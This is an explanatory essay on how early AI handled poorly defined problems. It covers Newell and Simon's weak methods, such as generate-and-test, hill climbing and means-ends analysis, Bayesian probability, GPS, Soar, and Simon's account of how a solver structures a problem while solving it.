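# Weak methods and probabilistic inference for poorly defined problems in early AI

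## Poorly defined problems and two ways of working with missing knowledge

A poorly defined problem is one whose starting information, allowed steps or test of success nobody has fully specified. Between the late 1950s and the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) proposed two general ways for computers to work on such problems. The first uses procedures that need very little information about a problem, such as producing candidate answers one at a time and checking each. Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Herbert Simon, called these procedures weak methods. The second treats whatever the solver does not know as uncertainty, expresses it in probabilities, and chooses between actions by weighing their possible results. Newell and Simon called the problems "ill-structured", while the psychologist Walter Reitman and the medical computing researcher John Fox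 called them "ill-defined".

### What can be missing

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) uses the design of a house as an example. The architect wants to make something new instead of starting from a standard plan, and begins without a definite test for a proposed design. The client may want a house that is comfortable and not too expensive, but no procedure can determine from a set of drawings whether the problem has been solved.

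The architect also has no list of the possibilities. Simon's attempt at one includes geodesic domes, A-frames, reinforced concrete, camel's hides and ice. It also has to cover ways of working, since one architect starts with the floor plan and another with the facade. He thought it hopeless to set the limits of such a list in advance, because an option outside them can turn up at any stage of the work.

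The architect also can predict only roughly from the drawings what the finished building will be like. Frank Lloyd Wright did not intend his roofs to leak, Simon noted, but they often did, and nobody predicted that New York's air would change the color of the Seagram Building. A scale model is evidence about the real house, but no table gives the probability that a roof of an untried shape will leak when its model looks sound.

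A doctor facing an unfamiliar illness has a fairly good test of success, because the patient recovers or does not, but lacks a list of the possible causes and figures for how often each cause produces a given symptom. Fox (1985), of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund Laboratories in London, gave the doctor who meets a new problem and the scientist who invents one as cases where "little may be known about their structure". A problem can therefore lack a test of success, a list of possibilities or the numbers that link evidence to conclusions, and it can lack one of these while having the others.

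### The definition of 1958

Newell and Simon first marked off these problems for an audience of operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan such things as production, transport and stocks. The occasion was a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon gave the address, and it came out in print as Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Newell (1969), in *Heuristic Programming*, quoted its three conditions for a well-structured problem:

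- Numerical variables can describe the problem.
- A well-defined objective function states the goal. (An objective function is a formula that gives each possible plan a score, such as its profit or its cost.)
- Algorithms exist that find the solution and state it in numbers.

Linear programming meets all of them. Suppose a factory has limited wood and labor and must decide how many tables and chairs to make. The quantities are numbers, the profit is the score, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method finds the most profitable mix. Any problem that fails one of the conditions counts as ill-structured. Newell admitted that this was a definition by exclusion, and that the 1958 paper contained no positive description of such problems.

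Simon and Newell argued in the address that computers had just begun to work on problems outside the well-structured class. With the new heuristic programs, they said, the way was open to "make the computer co-extensive with the human mind". They had two reasons. First, programs already proved theorems in logic, played checkers and recognized patterns, all tasks for which there was either no known algorithm or only one that required impractical amounts of computation. Second, people can handle ill-structured problems, so there was reason to expect these programs to handle them too, to the extent that they used the same processes as people. In 1969, Newell described the data behind the claim as fairly small, though by then programmers had also written programs that proved theorems in geometry, did symbolic integration and balanced assembly lines.

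### Reitman's objection

Reitman, who wrote the first extensive discussion of these problems, thought the programs proved much less. According to Newell, Reitman objected that every heuristic program of the time lacked an algorithm but was otherwise quite precisely defined. A theorem prover started from exact axioms, and an exact test determined whether it had found a proof. Such tasks might be a small and unusually well-defined part of the ill-structured class, in which case success with them showed little about the rest.

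Reitman's example of a poorly defined problem was the proverbial task of making a silk purse from a sow's ear. Nobody has specified exactly what counts as a silk purse or a sow's ear. A person who seriously attempted the task would look for ways to stretch both terms until other people accepted the result, perhaps by breaking the ear down chemically and making silk from the products. In Newell's account, almost all the problems people deal with are this loosely defined, which answers the objection that nobody really knows what the problem is when the goal is so loose.

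Reitman was right about the early programs. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his 1960 survey of the field, Minsky assumed throughout that each problem comes with a systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. Most of the experimental work he covered was on theorem proving and on games with precise rules, where that assumption holds. Finding a proof in logic is therefore ill-structured by the 1958 definition, because it involves no numerical variables and no practicable algorithm, but well defined by Minsky's, because a proof can be checked mechanically. The 1958 definition covers two different difficulties: not knowing how to reach an answer and not knowing what would count as one. The early programs had dealt only with the first.

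Newell did not contest this. He started from the problem solver and tied a problem's lack of structure to the strength of the methods the solver has. Simon later denied that there is a real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems.

### Search: spaces, operators and heuristics

Newell and Simon described problem solving as search through a problem space, which consists of the states a solver can consider and the operators that lead from one state to another. In chess, the states are arrangements of the pieces and the operators are moves. In formal logic, the states are expressions and the operators are rules of inference. The solver starts from an initial state and looks for a sequence of operators that leads to a desired state.

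The number of possible paths quickly becomes too large to search in full. If ten operators apply at every state, there are a million different sequences of six steps. Minsky estimated that searching every path would involve some 10^40 move choices in checkers and some 10^120 in chess, and concluded that faster hardware alone would never be enough. Programs therefore need heuristics, which are rules or scores that usually improve a search but guarantee nothing. In chess, one heuristic is to look at captures first. It will sometimes make a program miss the best move, but Minsky accepted occasional failures of this kind if performance improved overall.

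### Probability: belief, evidence and choice

In the Bayesian form of the probabilistic approach, a probability measures how strongly a person believes a proposition, given what that person knows. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), contrast this with the frequency view, which defines a probability as a proportion in some population of similar events, such as the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses. A Bayesian will assign a probability to a one-off event, but someone who holds the frequency view will not. Their example of such an event was the discovery of a room-temperature superconductor before the year 2000. The difference matters for poorly defined problems because much of what is uncertain in them has happened only once or not at all.

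Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising such a belief when evidence comes in. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence, and read P(H | E) as the probability of H given E. Then:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives an example in which 3% of a large population uses heroin, and a test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of nonusers. Out of 1,000 people, 30 are users, and on average 28.5 of them test positive. Of the 970 nonusers, 97 also test positive. A person picked at random who tests positive is therefore a user with probability 28.5/125.5, or about 0.227. This is more than seven times the prior of 3%, but the person is still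 probably not a user.

The calculation needs three numbers and a complete list of hypotheses, here just "user" and "nonuser". According to Henrion and colleagues, an expert can estimate the numbers where data are scarce, and Bayes' theorem will correct the estimates as data arrive. A missing hypothesis is harder to deal with.

Choosing an action requires values as well as beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an action's expected utility as the average utility (value) of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to decision theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

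*A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise and Henrion, 2013), a paper from a 1985 workshop, gave the standard betting argument for following the laws of probability. A person whose degrees of belief break these laws will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it will not should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. That person spends $1.20 to collect exactly $1. The argument concerns how people ought to reason, and Wise and Henrion agreed that psychologists have found people doing otherwise.

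Wise and Henrion also acknowledged how much information the full method requires. To describe completely how m true-or-false propositions bear on one another, someone has to specify 2^m − 1 probabilities, which is 1,023 for ten propositions and more than a billion for thirty. They found it "quite understandable" that the builders of expert systems, programs meant to match a human specialist in a narrow field, had avoided the full method.

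### Who took which side

The two approaches have common roots. Henrion and colleagues trace both AI and decision theory to research on systematic decision making in the 1940s, and the mathematician John von Neumann was prominent in both fields. The earliest work on diagnosis by computer, by Ledley and Lusted in 1959 and by Gorry and Barnett in 1968, was explicitly Bayesian. Many AI researchers then lost interest in this approach, partly because they thought decision theory was hopelessly intractable and too crude to express what experts know.

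Newell and Simon wrote for operations researchers and contrasted heuristic programs with exact algorithms; they were not arguing against probability. Newell's 1969 chapter appeared in a volume on operations research, and the practical question behind it was how far management science could extend into business judgment.

Probability became a subject of dispute in the 1980s, when expert systems had spread and most of their builders handled uncertainty with improvised numbers. The best known were the certainty factors of MYCIN, a medical program. Parsons (1994), in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, recalls that the mainstream thought probabilistic methods needed too much computation and too much data for realistic use. Supporters of probability felt that they were not getting a fair hearing and set up their own meeting, held in Los Angeles on 10–12 July 1985, according to Kanal and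 Lemmer (2013), in *Proceedings of the First Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (1985)*. The same year, Cheeseman (1985) argued in *In Defense of Probability* that the many rival schemes in the AI literature were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". He thought critics had made several mistakes, including treating a probability as a frequency rather than a measure of belief.

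Fox came to the debate from medical computing. In *Three Arguments for Extending the Framework of Probability*, Fox (1985) regretted that people had cast the matter as a rivalry and said that none of his arguments implied a challenge to classical methods. He argued only that standard probabilistic methods do not suit every problem, a weaker claim than Cheeseman's view that nothing besides probability was necessary. By Parsons's account, the meetings had calmed down by the end of the decade because, as people like him saw it, everyone had agreed to respect one another's views, while the probabilists thought that they had won. This is a participant's recollection, since Parsons called himself a non-probabilist and worked at the same cancer research institute as Fox.

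### Two meanings of "weak method"

Newell and Fox both recommended weak methods, but they meant different things by the phrase. For Newell, a weak method is a way of searching that needs little information about the problem. His prime example is generate-and-test, which requires only a way to produce candidates and a way to check them. A person can use it to open a safe by trying every combination, but the method has so little power that we still consider safes secure.

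Fox extended the term "weak method" to the handling of uncertainty, where it means a method that rests on few assumptions about how the evidence behaves. Many probabilistic programs assume conditional independence, for example that once the disease is known, one symptom makes another no more or less likely. With a new illness, nobody can say whether that is true. Fox wanted methods that would still work in such a case, for instance by recording that there is an argument for a diagnosis without attaching a number to it. He gave an example of knowledge that is hard to treat exactly, the maxim that "claiming a breakthrough in cancer is unwise", which influenced his employer's public relations although nobody could have defined a breakthrough.

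A method that is weak in Newell's sense can still be demanding in another respect. Generate-and-test assumes nothing about probabilities, but it needs a definite test, which the architect lacks. Fox's methods can work without exact figures, but they must be given the diagnoses to weigh. A weak search can also be combined with strong assumptions about uncertainty. Henrion and colleagues point out that in design and planning, where the main difficulty is constructing even one workable option, probabilities and utilities can guide the search among a very large number of options. A program that did this would find its candidates by a method that is weak in Newell's sense and rank them by one that Fox would call strong.

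## Weak methods: how they work and what their generality costs

Newell's 1969 chapter describes weak and strong methods in the same terms, so they can be compared. A method has three parts. The problem statement lists what a person must have before the method applies, the procedure is the steps that produce an answer, and the justification is the argument that these steps produce it. For the quadratic formula, the problem statement is an equation of the form ax² + bx + c = 0, and the procedure is to compute x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a. The justification is the algebra showing that substituting this value into the equation makes the left side zero.

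Newell rated methods by their generality and their power. Generality is the size of the set of problems that fit the method's problem statement. Power is how well the method does on those problems, measured by how often it finds a solution, how good the solution is, and how much time, memory or money it takes. A method for placing any physical resource is more general than a method for placing warehouses, because every warehouse problem is also a resource problem. Neither set of problems contains the other for a method that sets stock levels and one that schedules production, and Newell thought there was nothing interesting to say about which of those is more general.

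The procedure can use only the information in the problem statement, so that information limits the method's power. Each added condition gives the procedure another fact to use but also excludes some problems. For example, the simplex method always finds the most profitable mix of tables and chairs, but it requires a linear problem, in which twice as many chairs always need twice the wood and bring twice the profit.

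Newell drew two hypotheses from this. The generality hypothesis is that a problem solver is general only because it has a stock of methods that need less and less information, down to a few that apply to almost anything. The ill-structured problem hypothesis is that a problem is ill-structured for a particular solver when the solver's applicable methods fall below some threshold of power. Choosing a warehouse site is a well-structured problem for a firm that has a good program for the purpose, and an ill-structured one for a firm that has only general reasoning.

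### Generate-and-test

In generate-and-test, a generator produces candidates until one passes the test. People search this way for a lost sock once they have given up trying to remember where they left it. The test rules out wrong answers, but the method may return no answer at all if the generator stops early or works through an infinite set in an order that never reaches the solution.

A lock shows how many trials the method can take. If it has three dials with 100 numbers each, there are 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 combinations, and only one opens it. A person who works through them in order may need a million trials and will need about half a million on average. Someone who tries combinations at random and keeps no record will need a million on average, because they may repeat combinations that have already failed. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct number, the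 person can set the dials one at a time, in at most 100 trials each, or 300 in total. The number of combinations is the same, but fewer trials are needed because the click lets the person test each dial separately.

Bennett and Dietterich, in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, treat a safe as the test for each combination a safecracker tries. If the lock is sound, a failed combination gives no hint of how close it was. The safecracker cannot see inside the safe, so the only possible improvement is to avoid trying the same combination twice.

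### Match and hill climbing

Matching is faster than generate-and-test when all the candidates share a form. In one of Newell's examples, the task is to determine whether the logical expression (p ∨ q) → ((p ∨ q) ∨ (r → p)) has the form x → (x ∨ y). Here ∨ means "or", → means "if … then", and x and y stand for any expressions. Generate-and-test would write out instances of the form, of which there are infinitely many, until one was identical to the expression. Matching compares the form and the expression part by part. The first x has to be p ∨ q, the second x corresponds to another p ∨ q, which is consistent, and y has to be r → p. The work grows with the length of the form, however many instances it has. But matching requires a known form that covers all the candidates. If no single form describes them, the solver has to generate and test.

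Hill climbing needs a way to tell which of two candidates is better, and operators that produce new candidates from an existing one. The solver keeps the best candidate so far, applies operators to it until one gives an improvement, and continues from there. The method needs no test for a finished solution, which is useful for problems like the architect's. One early program wrote other programs by picking instructions at random, and used hill climbing to adjust the odds of picking each instruction. It changed the odds slightly, tried them on a batch of problems, and kept the change if the results improved.

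Hill climbing can stop at a local peak that is not the highest point. Suppose eight points in a row have heights 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 6, 9 and 7, and each step leads to a neighboring point. A climb that starts at the left end stops at 5, because both neighbors are lower, and never reaches 9. The method is guaranteed to find the highest point only if there is a single hill. Bennett and Dietterich add that there must be no flat stretches either, because no step on level ground is an improvement.

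### Heuristic search and means-ends analysis

Heuristic search looks for a path of operators from a starting state to a desired one. Unlike hill climbing, it keeps a list of the states it has reached, so it can go back and continue from an earlier one. If about B operators apply at each state, a search D steps deep reaches about B^D states. A heuristic that discards all but three of ten operators at each state cuts a six-step search from a million states to 3^6, or 729, but it misses every solution that needs a discarded operator.

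The order in which the solver takes states from the list also matters. Almost all the early game-playing programs took the newest state first. This produces a depth-first search, which follows one line of play as far as it can before trying another. Some theorem provers took the oldest state first, which produces a breadth-first search. One of these was the Logic Theorist, which Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw completed in 1956. It worked backward from the theorem it had to prove toward theorems it already had, and used matching to detect when it had reached one. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*.

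Means-ends analysis is a form of heuristic search that chooses operators based on the difference between the current state and the goal. *In Pursuit of Mind*, by Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), illustrates it with a trip from Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The largest difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that best reduces it is a commercial flight. The traveler cannot board a plane yet because they have no ticket and are not at an airport. The solver treats each of these obstacles as a subproblem and works on it in the same way.

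Means-ends analysis requires more information than plain heuristic search. The solver needs a goal that it can compare with the current state and a table showing which operators reduce which differences. Chess meets the first requirement poorly because many positions are checkmate, so a test for checkmate does not give the solver a single position to aim for.

### Induction

Induction is a search for a rule that fits a set of examples. The solver needs the examples and a set of possible forms for the rule, but the problem almost never supplies the forms. The solver tries the forms one at a time, usually from simple to complex, fills in each form's blanks by matching it against the examples, and keeps a rule that fits every example.

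In one of Newell's examples, three strings belong to a concept (xoxox, xoxxo and oxoxo), three do not (xooxo, xxoox and xoooo), and the problem is to decide whether oxxxo belongs. The rules "no two o's in a row" and "contains xox" both fit all six strings, but the first includes oxxxo and the second excludes it. A program's answer therefore depends on which forms of rule it has in stock and the order in which it tries them. Newell regarded choosing this stock as the real inductive step, and if the right rule is not in it, the method cannot succeed.

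### A program built from weak methods

Larger programs combine these methods. Newell's example from management is a program by Kuehn and Hamburger that chooses where a company should put its warehouses. More warehouses make deliveries cheaper but cost more to run, and the program looks for the set of sites with the lowest total cost. Its inputs are the locations of customers and factories, the sales to each customer, a list of possible sites, and the costs of transport and operation. With 20 possible sites there are 2^20, or about a million, sets to choose from.

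The program starts with no warehouses and adds one at a time. It first ranks the sites by how much each would save on local customers alone, and keeps the best few. It calculates the total cost of adding each of these, then adds the site that lowers the cost most and drops any that would not lower it. This is a steepest-ascent version of hill climbing, because the program compares all the available steps before taking one. Even without the initial ranking, 20 sites would need at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 cost calculations. When no candidate sites are left, a second stage closes any warehouse that costs more than it saves, which can happen when later ones have taken over its customers. A third stage tries each remaining warehouse at other places in its own territory.

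None of this guarantees the cheapest set. Suppose the customers live in two cities, and the possible warehouse sites are the two cities and a town halfway between them. A warehouse costs 100 to run. Supplying a city costs nothing from its own warehouse, 70 from the town and 150 from the other city. The best single site is the town, at 100 + 70 + 70 = 240, against 250 for either city. Adding a city warehouse would then raise the total to 270, so the program stops adding. Moving the warehouse to a city would raise the total to 250. The program therefore ends at 240, although one warehouse in each city would cost only 200.

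### Weakening a strong method

If information limits a method's power, then removing conditions from a strong method should gradually turn it into a weak one. Newell tried this with the simplex method. In the weakest version, the only information available is that the score has a single peak within the limits. The solver can climb toward the peak in steps of any size and direction, but many steps go outside the limits or lower the score.

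The next version adds the assumption that if a change in one variable helps, more of the same change helps too. The solver can then push a variable as far as the limits allow, and has to consider only points on the boundary. A further assumption extends this to exchanges, so that if making some tables instead of chairs raises the profit, making still more tables instead of chairs raises it further. With full linearity, the solver has to consider only a finite set of points. For two products and two limits there are at most six, whereas the weakest version has to search a whole plane. The simplex method also calculates in advance which steps will raise the score, so it does not have to try them and compare.

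Newell did not work out every step in the sequence, and he acknowledged that linear programming was an especially favorable case.

### Evidence from people, and Newell's doubts

Newell also considered people who deal with ill-structured problems for a living. If they had unknown strong methods, they should do better than simple mechanical procedures. In the three cases he examined, they did not. Clarkson wrote a program that chose investments about as well as the bank trust officer it imitated. In a long series of studies, statistical formulas judged patients at least as well as clinical psychologists did, even when the psychologists had met the patients. Harris found that college football coaches predicted the results of games slightly worse than formulas that newspapers printed each week.

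These results count against hidden strong methods, but they show little about whether people use the weak methods on Newell's list. He admitted that only Clarkson's study, among these, had looked closely at how the person worked. Clarkson's program also used a rather large amount of information about investments, so its success does not show that weak methods are enough on their own.

Newell's chapter ends with several difficulties, the largest being that methods are only one part of problem solving. A person may solve a problem by suddenly recognizing what kind of problem it is. Much of the power may lie in the tests that a solver applies, which the methods leave almost entirely unspecified. Someone also has to see that a method fits before using it, and a novice finds it hard to recognize a business problem as one of linear programming. People also collect information long before they know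 what they will use it for, and they construct new methods and new ways of representing a problem. Newell conceded that his discussion of methods is largely irrelevant if the ability to handle ill-structured problems lies in any of these.

Newell also had no good measure of information. Requiring the factory to make whole tables and chairs makes the problem harder, even though it adds a condition to the problem statement and so ought to allow a more powerful method. Newell wrote that his hypotheses stood on "foundations of sand".

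The last difficulty Newell raises is vague information, which affects probability as much as search. A probability is an exact number attached to an uncertain event, and a problem statement is an exact description that many situations can fit. But a person with an ill-structured problem may have no exact expression of any kind. Newell thought that until this was explained, the question of what an ill-structured problem is would be only half answered.

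### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Simon and Shaw had already tried to build general intelligence around one weak method, means-ends analysis. Their Logic Theorist worked only on logic. In 1957 they began the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept the procedure for solving problems separate from the description of the task. GPS solved problems in several domains, and Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, calls it the closest thing to a working artificial intelligence seen by 1959. Later planning programs, like GPS, turned each unmet condition into a subproblem.

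The General Problem Solver (GPS) was less general than its name suggests. Ohlsson points out that someone had to write a new table of differences and operators for each type of task. Laird and Rosenbloom add that a programmer also had to formulate the problem, for instance by deciding that tickets and money matter for a trip. Deciding what to include is a large part of solving an unfamiliar problem, and GPS could start only after a person had done that.

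GPS was also a poor model of people on some tasks. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. According to Ohlsson, Greeno found in 1974 that people solve it in short runs of forward moves, without the stack of subgoals that GPS would build.

These failures show that a weak method can need more information than its general description suggests. They do not refute the generality hypothesis of 1969, which is about a collection of methods and allows for forward search as well as means-ends analysis.

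### The objection that knowledge does the work

Expert systems led to a broader objection. Their builders found that a program containing a specialist's knowledge could match the specialist with little attention to general problem solving. One of the best known, R1, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. According to Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986), in *Soar*, it had 3,300 rules and descriptions of more than 7,000 components by about 1984. At each point it recognized what to do as directly as possible, with as little search as possible.

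Search still had a place in the field. *Organization of Expert Systems* (1982), a tutorial, begins with problems that have reliable data and few enough possible solutions to search exhaustively, then relaxes these assumptions one at a time. In preliminary analyses, Bennett and Dietterich treated both MYCIN and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules, as generate-and-test programs that were stronger than the weak methods because their builders had moved expert knowledge into the generator. On this reading, the objection is right that the power comes from knowledge, but the knowledge still works through a generator and a test.

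### One program for all the weak methods

In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell (1983) proposed a way to combine general methods with specific knowledge. Their program always searches a problem space, and each piece of knowledge about the task is a separate rule that favors or rules out certain steps. A conventional program instead stores each method as a block of code and selects a block to run. In Laird and Newell's design, the rules determine which weak method the program follows. For example, if the program can compare two states and has a rule that prefers whichever step leads to the better one, it does hill climbing, even though nobody has written a hill-climbing procedure.

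They built this into Soar, a general problem-solving program. One version of Soar worked on the eight puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one empty square. It scored a move 1 if the move put a tile in its proper place, −1 if the move took a tile out of its place, and 0 otherwise, and it preferred moves with higher scores. Laird and colleagues reported that Soar had run more than a dozen weak methods, most of them on several small tasks.

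They also rebuilt part of R1 in Soar, which let them measure how much knowledge reduces search. The basic version had 232 rules, including some describing the parts of a computer and the permitted ways of assembling them, but none about which step to prefer. It completed a small configuration task in 1,731 decision cycles, each of which settles one choice. With two such preference rules added, it needed 243 cycles, and with eight more it needed 150.

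Ten rules removed more than 90% of the work, and the first two accounted for most of the saving. This supports the objection that specific knowledge provides the power. But the basic version finished the task without any of the ten, so search can make up for missing knowledge. The test was limited to one small task, in a version that covered about 16% of what R1 could do. Like GPS, the basic version also depended on people to turn the problem into states and operators first.

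Bennett and Dietterich raised a different objection, that the universal weak method combines pieces of knowledge people have already found but does not itself turn a weak solver into a stronger one. They also cited Laird and Newell's admission that the automatic combination must break down once the knowledge becomes complex enough, at a point nobody could yet identify.

Soar's learning mechanism, called chunking, partly addresses this complaint. When Soar has no rule for choosing between steps, it sets up a subgoal, such as trying each step and scoring the result. It then stores what it found as a new rule, so it can choose without searching in similar situations. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes later additions, including reinforcement learning and separate memories for events and facts.

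### Did the search for general strategies fail?

Ohlsson, who had trained in Newell and Simon's approach, concluded that their search for general problem-solving strategies had failed. Newell, Simon and their students recorded people thinking aloud, worked out each person's strategy and wrote a program that reproduced it. Each analysis succeeded on its own, but different people solved the same problem in different ways, and nobody found a way to combine the results into general laws. The universal weak method had little effect on psychology. Researchers turned to the fixed machinery that carries out strategies, such as memory, and from the early 1990s problem solving no longer drove work on complex thought.

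Ohlsson knew of only one general regularity about heuristics, which he credited to the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Very specific heuristics are useful because they specify exactly what to do, such as which red button to press to turn on a particular projector, and very general ones ("find the power button") are useful because they apply widely. Those in between offer neither advantage. This is compatible with Newell's claim that power falls as generality rises, since a heuristic with little power can still be useful for its breadth.

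Ohlsson's argument is mainly about psychology. It shows that no single strategy describes how people solve problems, and that knowing the list of weak methods does not let us predict which one a person will use. It does not show that weak methods are poor tools for computers. Ohlsson still regards heuristic search as the best account of how people approach unfamiliar problems, though a seriously incomplete one.

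### Language models with automatic tests

Generate-and-test has since become much more powerful, because language models can serve as the generator. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to a computer program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The system keeps promising versions and builds further proposals on them, so it also resembles hill climbing on many candidates at once. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Machine-checked mathematics works similarly. A language model writes a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts it only if every step is valid.

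It is unclear whether a system with so much knowledge in its generator still uses a weak method. Bennett and Dietterich describe how programs gain power when knowledge moves from the test into the generator. To solve x + 3 = 10, a naive program generates whole numbers and tests each one. A better program subtracts 3 from 10 and generates only 7, so it no longer needs a test. This program is more powerful but less flexible. The naive generator could solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 with a new test, but a generator that produces only 7 could not.

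A language model does not fit this trade-off well. Its generator contains a great deal of specific knowledge about many subjects, most of which comes from training on text and code rather than from the test for the problem at hand. The same model can be used on another problem by replacing the test.

By Newell's definition the method is still weak, because its problem statement requires only a generator and a test, but the solver as a whole is not weak. The information in the problem statement limits how powerful a method can be, and a generator can be anything from a list of whole numbers to a model trained on a large part of what people have written. Newell's scheme counts both as the same requirement, which is another result of lacking a good measure of information. The expert-system builders were right that specific knowledge provides most of the power, but they had to collect it separately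 for each field, while one language model can supply it for many.

Under the ill-structured problem hypothesis, an ill-structured problem can become well-structured for a solver with such a generator. This applies most clearly where a computer can check or score each candidate, as with proofs and programs. The architect's client cannot provide such a test, however good the generator of designs is.

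## How a solver builds the problem while solving it

Every method on Newell's list starts from a problem statement that somebody has already written. Simon's 1973 paper is about how solvers arrive at such a statement and keep changing it after the search begins. Newell had linked ill-structured problems to weak methods. Simon left open whether the methods would be weak or strong, and asked whether existing kinds of programs could handle such problems. He concluded that they could if they had a large memory and a way to retrieve the relevant part of it at the right moment.

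### Six criteria, and two problems that fail some of them

Simon thought it impossible to define a well-structured problem formally. Instead he collected the requirements that people had proposed at one time or another, and called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets them:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. A problem space can represent the starting state, the goal and every state the solver may reach or consider.
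3. The space can represent every permitted step, and also steps that the rules forbid but the solver may want to think about.
4. One or more problem spaces can represent any knowledge the solver can acquire about the problem.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the space predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

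The fourth criterion is a difficulty even for proving theorems in logic, which looks like the clearest case of a well-structured problem. A mechanical proof checker meets the first criterion, and the fifth does not matter because a proof has no effects on the outside world. The fourth is difficult because a solver can use resources from outside the original problem space. For example, someone proving a theorem of propositional logic can write out a truth table, which shows whether an expression is true for each combination of true and false parts. The table is outside the space because it is neither an expression nor a rule of inference. The person may also borrow the plan of a similar proof. Some programs of the time could do such things too. If a problem is well structured only when someone has specified all these resources in advance, then a theorem that a person proves by thinking of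 a new resource was never well structured. Simon added that a theorem can be out of reach in one space and easy in another.

Chess also has trouble with the first and fifth criteria. A best move exists in principle, but no program can calculate it. A program instead chooses the move that scores highest on an approximate formula, which may not be the winning one. Chess programs are now far stronger than any person, but they still rely on estimates. The score is also a prediction about a real game, and the opponent's reply may prove it wrong. The player cannot take the move back and has to start again from the new position. Simon therefore called chess well structured in the small, while the player considers a single move, and ill structured in the large, over the whole game.

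Simon concluded that problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. This seemed to support critics who said that people did the real problem solving before the program started. Newell and Simon replied that if preparation were the only difficulty, only the first in a series of similar puzzles would be hard, because the solver could reuse the same problem space for the rest. Since the later puzzles are hard too, searching a prepared space must also take real work, but this does not explain how to prepare one. Simon accepted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into giving problems a structure.

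### Solving and recognizing in turn

In Simon's explanation, a problem solver such as GPS works on a small, definite subproblem, and a recognition process compares the current state of the work with what is in memory. When the recognition process finds a familiar feature, it retrieves the information stored with that feature and adds it to the problem space. The new information may be a constraint, a subgoal or another source of alternatives. The problem solver then carries on in the changed space until the recognition process interrupts it again.

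The solver alternates between building the problem and solving it because it is serial and can use only a few pieces of information at a time. Almost everything in a large memory is irrelevant to any one step. Even if the solver collected all the information that might matter before starting, it would still have to search that collection for what each step needed.

In Simon's example, an architect begins with little more than the instruction to design a house. The client has given the size of the family and a budget, which Simon expected the architect to multiply by 1.5 or 2. The task brings to mind other things to settle early, such as the lot, the style and the number of stories. The architect then breaks "house" down into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring.

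When the architect reaches the heating system, he or she gets its requirements from memory or a handbook. In Simon's example, these were an indoor temperature of 70 degrees, a lowest outdoor temperature of −5, and a figure for how fast heat passes through the walls. Suppose the walls and roof cover 2,000 square feet, and each square foot loses 0.1 BTU (a unit of heat) per hour for every degree of difference between inside and outside. On the coldest day, when the difference is 75 degrees, the house loses 2,000 × 0.1 × 75 = 15,000 BTU per hour, so the furnace must supply at least that much. Nobody had written down this requirement when the work began. The architect now has a definite test for the furnace, though still none for the house as a whole.

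Simon supported this account with Sir Oswyn Murray's description, then fifty years old, of how the British navy designed a battleship. Senior officers first set out the speed, range, guns and armor they wanted. The Director of Naval Construction drew up provisional schemes, then called in the engineers to place the engines and shafts, the ordnance department to place the guns, and later the specialists in torpedoes, wiring, boats and signals. About fourteen departments helped settle the final details. The specialists served as the memory, and consulting one of them was equivalent to retrieving information from memory.

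Murray's account shows that a large organization can design something complicated in this way. It is weak evidence about computers, because people did all the recognizing. Simon's closest precedent among programs was the early chess program he wrote with Newell and Shaw. It had separate move generators for goals such as king safety, and each became active when the position had the relevant features. Simon also mentioned a program he had recently built with John Hayes, which read the instructions for simple problems and turned them into input for a solver like GPS. But no program yet had a very large memory it could use to keep revising a problem, and Simon acknowledged that researchers had little experience building one.

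### Correcting a model by acting on it

The architect finds most of the missing information in memory and reference books. A robot also has to get information from its surroundings. It plans with an internal model that leaves out most of the physical detail and predicts the effects of actions only roughly. Simon excluded programs that worked in simulated worlds, such as Terry Winograd's system for moving toy blocks, because they start with a complete and accurate description.

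Suppose a robot's model predicts that a push will move a box one meter, but the box stops after 60 centimeters because the floor is carpeted. The robot observes where the box is, corrects its model and plans the next push from there. Simon called this kind of temporary correction adaptation or feedback. If boxes keep stopping short on carpet, the robot can change its rule for predicting the effect of a push, which Simon called learning. After each correction, the robot again has a definite problem, slightly different from the last.

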